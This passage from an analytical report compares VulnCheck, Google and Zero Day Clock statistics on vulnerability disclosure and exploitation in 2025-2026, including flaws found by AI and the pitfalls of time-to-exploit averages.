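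VulnCheck's later figures are harder to interpret. By mid-August its researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, a pace about 40% higher than in 2025. But Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that the most common reason for rejecting a GitHub entry was that it contained no exploit code, so the higher pace is weak evidence about attacks.

Josh Bressers's count of 1,363 exploited flaws, made in mid-November when the year's records had reached 100,000, could matter much more. If Bressers counted the same way as the first-half study, attackers began using 83 flaws a month through June and about 190 a month afterward. Growth in exploitation would then have caught up with growth in records. But the Zero Day Clock, a public website that combines VulnCheck's catalog with several others, had only 674 exploited flaws for the year by the end of August, so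 nearly all of the increase would have to come from the following ten weeks. That is possible, but a difference in counting is at least as likely.

### Google's figures through August

Google Threat Intelligence Group examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026 and rated each flaw's risk on its own scale instead of CVSS. The table combines figures from Markovic and from Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The fourth row is the second row minus the third.

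| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws first attacked after a fix, per month | 2.5 | 7 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high-risk | 28 | 75 |

*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that exploitation grew by almost 100%, but the monthly averages show growth of about 70%. Roughly 60% of the increase came from flaws that already had a fix. Zero-days grew less, and 22 of them came in August. Excluding August, there were between nine and ten zero-days a month on average.

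Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and turn patches into attacks. The counts can't confirm this, but they are consistent with the rise in attacks that VulnCheck reported during the first month after publication.

The increase in high-risk flaws is the most worrying result. Google's Kelli Vanderlee, quoted by Greig, defines these as flaws that attackers can use reliably and on a wide scale, without major obstacles. They made up about 3% of disclosures in 2026, but their share of exploited flaws rose from 22% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, and the number exploited each month quadrupled. This is partly because attackers had more of them to use, as monthly disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Analysts may also rate a flaw higher once they have seen an attack, which would exaggerate the change.

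Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered allow *remote code execution*, meaning that an attacker can run commands on the machine from elsewhere. The share among other flaws was 26%. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, gives the full split by risk:

| Google's rating | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| High | 4% | 3% |

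Among AI-found flaws, medium-risk ones are much more common than low-risk ones, but high-risk ones, which attackers used most, are hardly more common than low-risk ones. Google thinks the difference largely reflects which code people choose to search. A company that pays for an AI search will start with its most sensitive code.

An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and BeyondTrust released a fix in early February. Within four days of publication, Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw, and five more groups were using it within the week. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

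### Why the two studies disagree

| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 | First eight months of 2026 with all of 2025 |
| Flaws counted | First evidence of exploitation in the period, any age | Disclosed and exploited in the period |
| Exploited flaws per month | 83 | 18 |
| Growth | 10% | About 70% |
| Exploited flaws as a share of new ones | 1.4% | 0.23% |

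The monthly totals probably differ because the sources track different attacks. A third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws were in content management systems, mostly plugins for the website builder WordPress, and companies that specialize in WordPress security reported many of them first. Google presumably sees more of the attacks on large organizations. Totals from other catalogs differ just as much. For the same half-year, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 exploited flaws, while CISA's catalog lists 82. Flashpoint also counted 8% more disclosures than in the previous period, while VulnCheck counted 45% more.

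The studies also define early attacks differently. VulnCheck counts an attack as early if it began on or before the day the CVE record was published. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public. If a vendor publishes the patch and record in the morning and attacks start that evening, VulnCheck counts the attacks as early, but Google does not count the flaw as a zero-day.

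The growth rates are harder to reconcile. Excluding flaws more than a year old brings VulnCheck's method closer to Google's, but VulnCheck's count is then only 23% above the 2025 average, far short of 70%. The extra two months explain some of the remaining gap, because August had so many zero-days. Even before August, though, Google's monthly zero-day count was somewhat above its 2025 level, while VulnCheck's nearest equivalent had fallen. The rest probably comes from differences in what each organization can see, but neither study contains enough detail to confirm this.

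VulnCheck's and Google's findings on AI are easier to combine, because VulnCheck measured how often attackers used AI-found flaws and Google measured what an attacker could do with them. The two can differ, since a flaw that gives full control of an obscure program may never attract an attack.

According to DeepStrike, Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, the first eight months of 2026 had about 88, so this year's total will almost certainly be the highest of the four. Past totals may still rise as investigators discover old attacks.

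### How an average time to exploit turns negative

Sergej Epp, head of security at Sysdig, started the Zero Day Clock to show how quickly attackers turn published flaws into attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, the clock's median time from disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 in 2021. IT Brief New Zealand (2026) reported that the mean stood at minus eight hours on 23 July 2026, compared with 21.5 days for 2025. A negative time means the attack came before disclosure.

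The fall is probably real but exaggerated at both ends. Jericho (2026) objects in *Zero Day Clock* that almost nobody systematically tracked exploited flaws in 2018. The site's early method used the date CISA's catalog listed a flaw as evidence of exploitation, but the catalog didn't exist in 2018, so a flaw that attackers used immediately that year could get an exploitation date three years later. Jericho also points out that the site did not clearly define "exploit", which can mean anything from a demonstration to code used in real attacks.

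The recent figures have the opposite problem, because slow attacks on new flaws haven't happened yet. Suppose maintainers publish ten flaws in January. Attackers first use four 30 days before publication, four 20 days after it, and two 600 days after it.

| When someone calculates the average | Flaws with a known attack | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| That July | 8 | −5 days |
| Two years later | 10 | 116 days |

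The attackers behaved the same way in both rows. StackHawk (2026) acknowledges that 2026 is a partial year, but argues that the mean is hard to dismiss because the site removes the extremes before averaging. Removing extremes keeps a few odd cases from distorting the mean, but it doesn't account for attacks that haven't happened yet.

A negative average is also useless to an operator, who can't install a patch before it exists. Reporting the share of zero-days separately and giving a time only for the rest would be clearer. In VulnCheck's data, leaving out flaws attacked on or before publication day raises the 2025 median to about a year. But the share of the remaining flaws that attackers used within 31 days rose from 13% in 2025 to 20% in early 2026. That 20% matters more than the median because operators take a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw in CISA's catalog.

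Even this figure can change considerably depending on where the measurement starts and which flaws it includes. StackHawk cites an earlier Google analysis in which attackers exploited 56% of already-disclosed flaws within a month of the patch.

### Two counts that the Zero Day Clock keeps apart

The Zero Day Clock's front page now shows the number of published flaws beside the number of exploited ones, under the rule "Two counts, never one ratio". According to the site, the number of CVE records grows as more organizations issue CVE identifiers, so dividing exploited flaws by records would make defenders look more successful each time another vendor started numbering its flaws.

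The Linux kernel shows roughly how large this effect is. According to Antipov, about 5,000 of the records from January to August mention the kernel, and Google found no exploited zero-day among them. Without those records, Google's exploited share would be about 0.25% instead of 0.23%, so one project's numbering policy makes the danger look almost a tenth smaller. Duplicate records also lower the share. Jericho (2026) describes researchers who "farm" identifiers by requesting several for the same flaw, often in hobby software that no business will ever use.

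The site adds that this is not why exploited flaws increased. That is only partly right, because an attacked flaw usually needs an identifier before it can enter a catalog. VulnCheck links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to WordPress security companies that began assigning identifiers to plugin flaws on a large scale. The Zero Day Clock's own data fit this explanation, since listings for web publishing software rose from about 6 a month in 2021 to 26 in 2026, while those for operating systems barely changed. Some of those plugins were probably under attack before their flaws had identifiers.

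Another of the site's charts does use ratios. It shows that attackers exploit about 270 of every 10,000 critical flaws within 90 days of publication, compared with 92 of every 10,000 high-severity ones. This ratio is more useful because it covers the same 90-day period for every flaw, and a change in numbering affects both groups. The same approach could track defenders' progress from year to year if applied to a fixed set of products whose vendors had not changed how they number flaws.

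### Attacks and discoveries that go unrecorded

Catalogs list only attacks that somebody has noticed. runZero's *KEVology* found that ready-made attack tools often exist days, weeks or years before CISA lists a flaw. Researchers also set up *honeypots*, decoy machines that record attempted break-ins, but these cover some products much better than others. The honeypots behind the Zero Day Clock's charts have recorded attacks on 45% of the known exploited flaws in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple products.

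This delay matters most for the newest flaws. Of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck listed in 2025, only 38% had been attacked by the end of the first month after publication, and 36% had their first known attack more than a year after publication. It will therefore take until at least October 2027 to judge how dangerous the 17,001 records from October 2026 were.

The figures for AI-found flaws also depend on public credits, which cover few of the flaws that vendors find in their own code. If vendors fix most of those before anyone attacks, the true exploitation rate for AI-found flaws is below 1.3%. But attackers don't publicly credit the AI tools they use to find flaws, so the 1,061 flaws are defenders' discoveries and can't be used to measure how much AI helps attackers. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed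 with AI. The criminals had planned to use it in a mass attack.

### Three readings of the figures

Garrity thinks disclosure is working. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) quotes his view that frontier models currently help defenders strengthen software more than they help attackers find flaws first. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) makes the same case and adds that vendors find many of the flaws themselves. On this view, most of the surge in reported flaws reflects overdue repairs. Each flaw that Google finds in Chrome and fixes through an automatic update is one fewer for attackers to discover. The fall in attacks that occur on or before the day a flaw is published supports this view.

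If vendors are removing flaws before attackers find them, zero-days should become rarer. Several more months like August would be strong evidence against Garrity's reading. His data also end in June, only two or three months after Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI introduced their main bug-finding systems.

Google's *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) predicted in April that AI would eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition would create a "critical window of risk". Attacks would rise some months after disclosures, because attackers can work from a published patch while operators are still installing it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant have now found an automated system that exploits patched flaws without human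 input.

The evidence since June favors this view over Garrity's, especially if Bressers's count is accurate. A good test would be to count how many flaws published in the second half of 2026 are used by attackers within a year of publication. If that number is no higher than for the second half of 2025, using the same products and catalog, either Google's warning was wrong or defenders fixed flaws quickly enough to prevent a rise.

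A third reading is that the record number of new flaws distracts from old ones that operators never patched, which attackers can use without needing new ones. Verizon's data best support this reading. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports that 184 million instances of known exploited flaws were still open after 28 days, up from 31 million in 2022, and that nearly half of the flaws attackers persistently use are older ones. The Zero Day Clock also urges readers to look at old flaws that everyone assumes were patched long ago. In the first week of September, its honeypots recorded attempts to use flaws from 2017, 2018 and 2019.

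VulnCheck's data seem to show the opposite, because flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of newly exploited flaws in 2025 to 30% in early 2026. But its catalog counts only the first known exploitation of each flaw, so the 2026 total excludes a flaw that attackers have used every day since 2017. Investigations of break-ins would be a better test. If most break-ins began with flaws that had been public for less than a month, fixing old flaws first would be the wrong priority.
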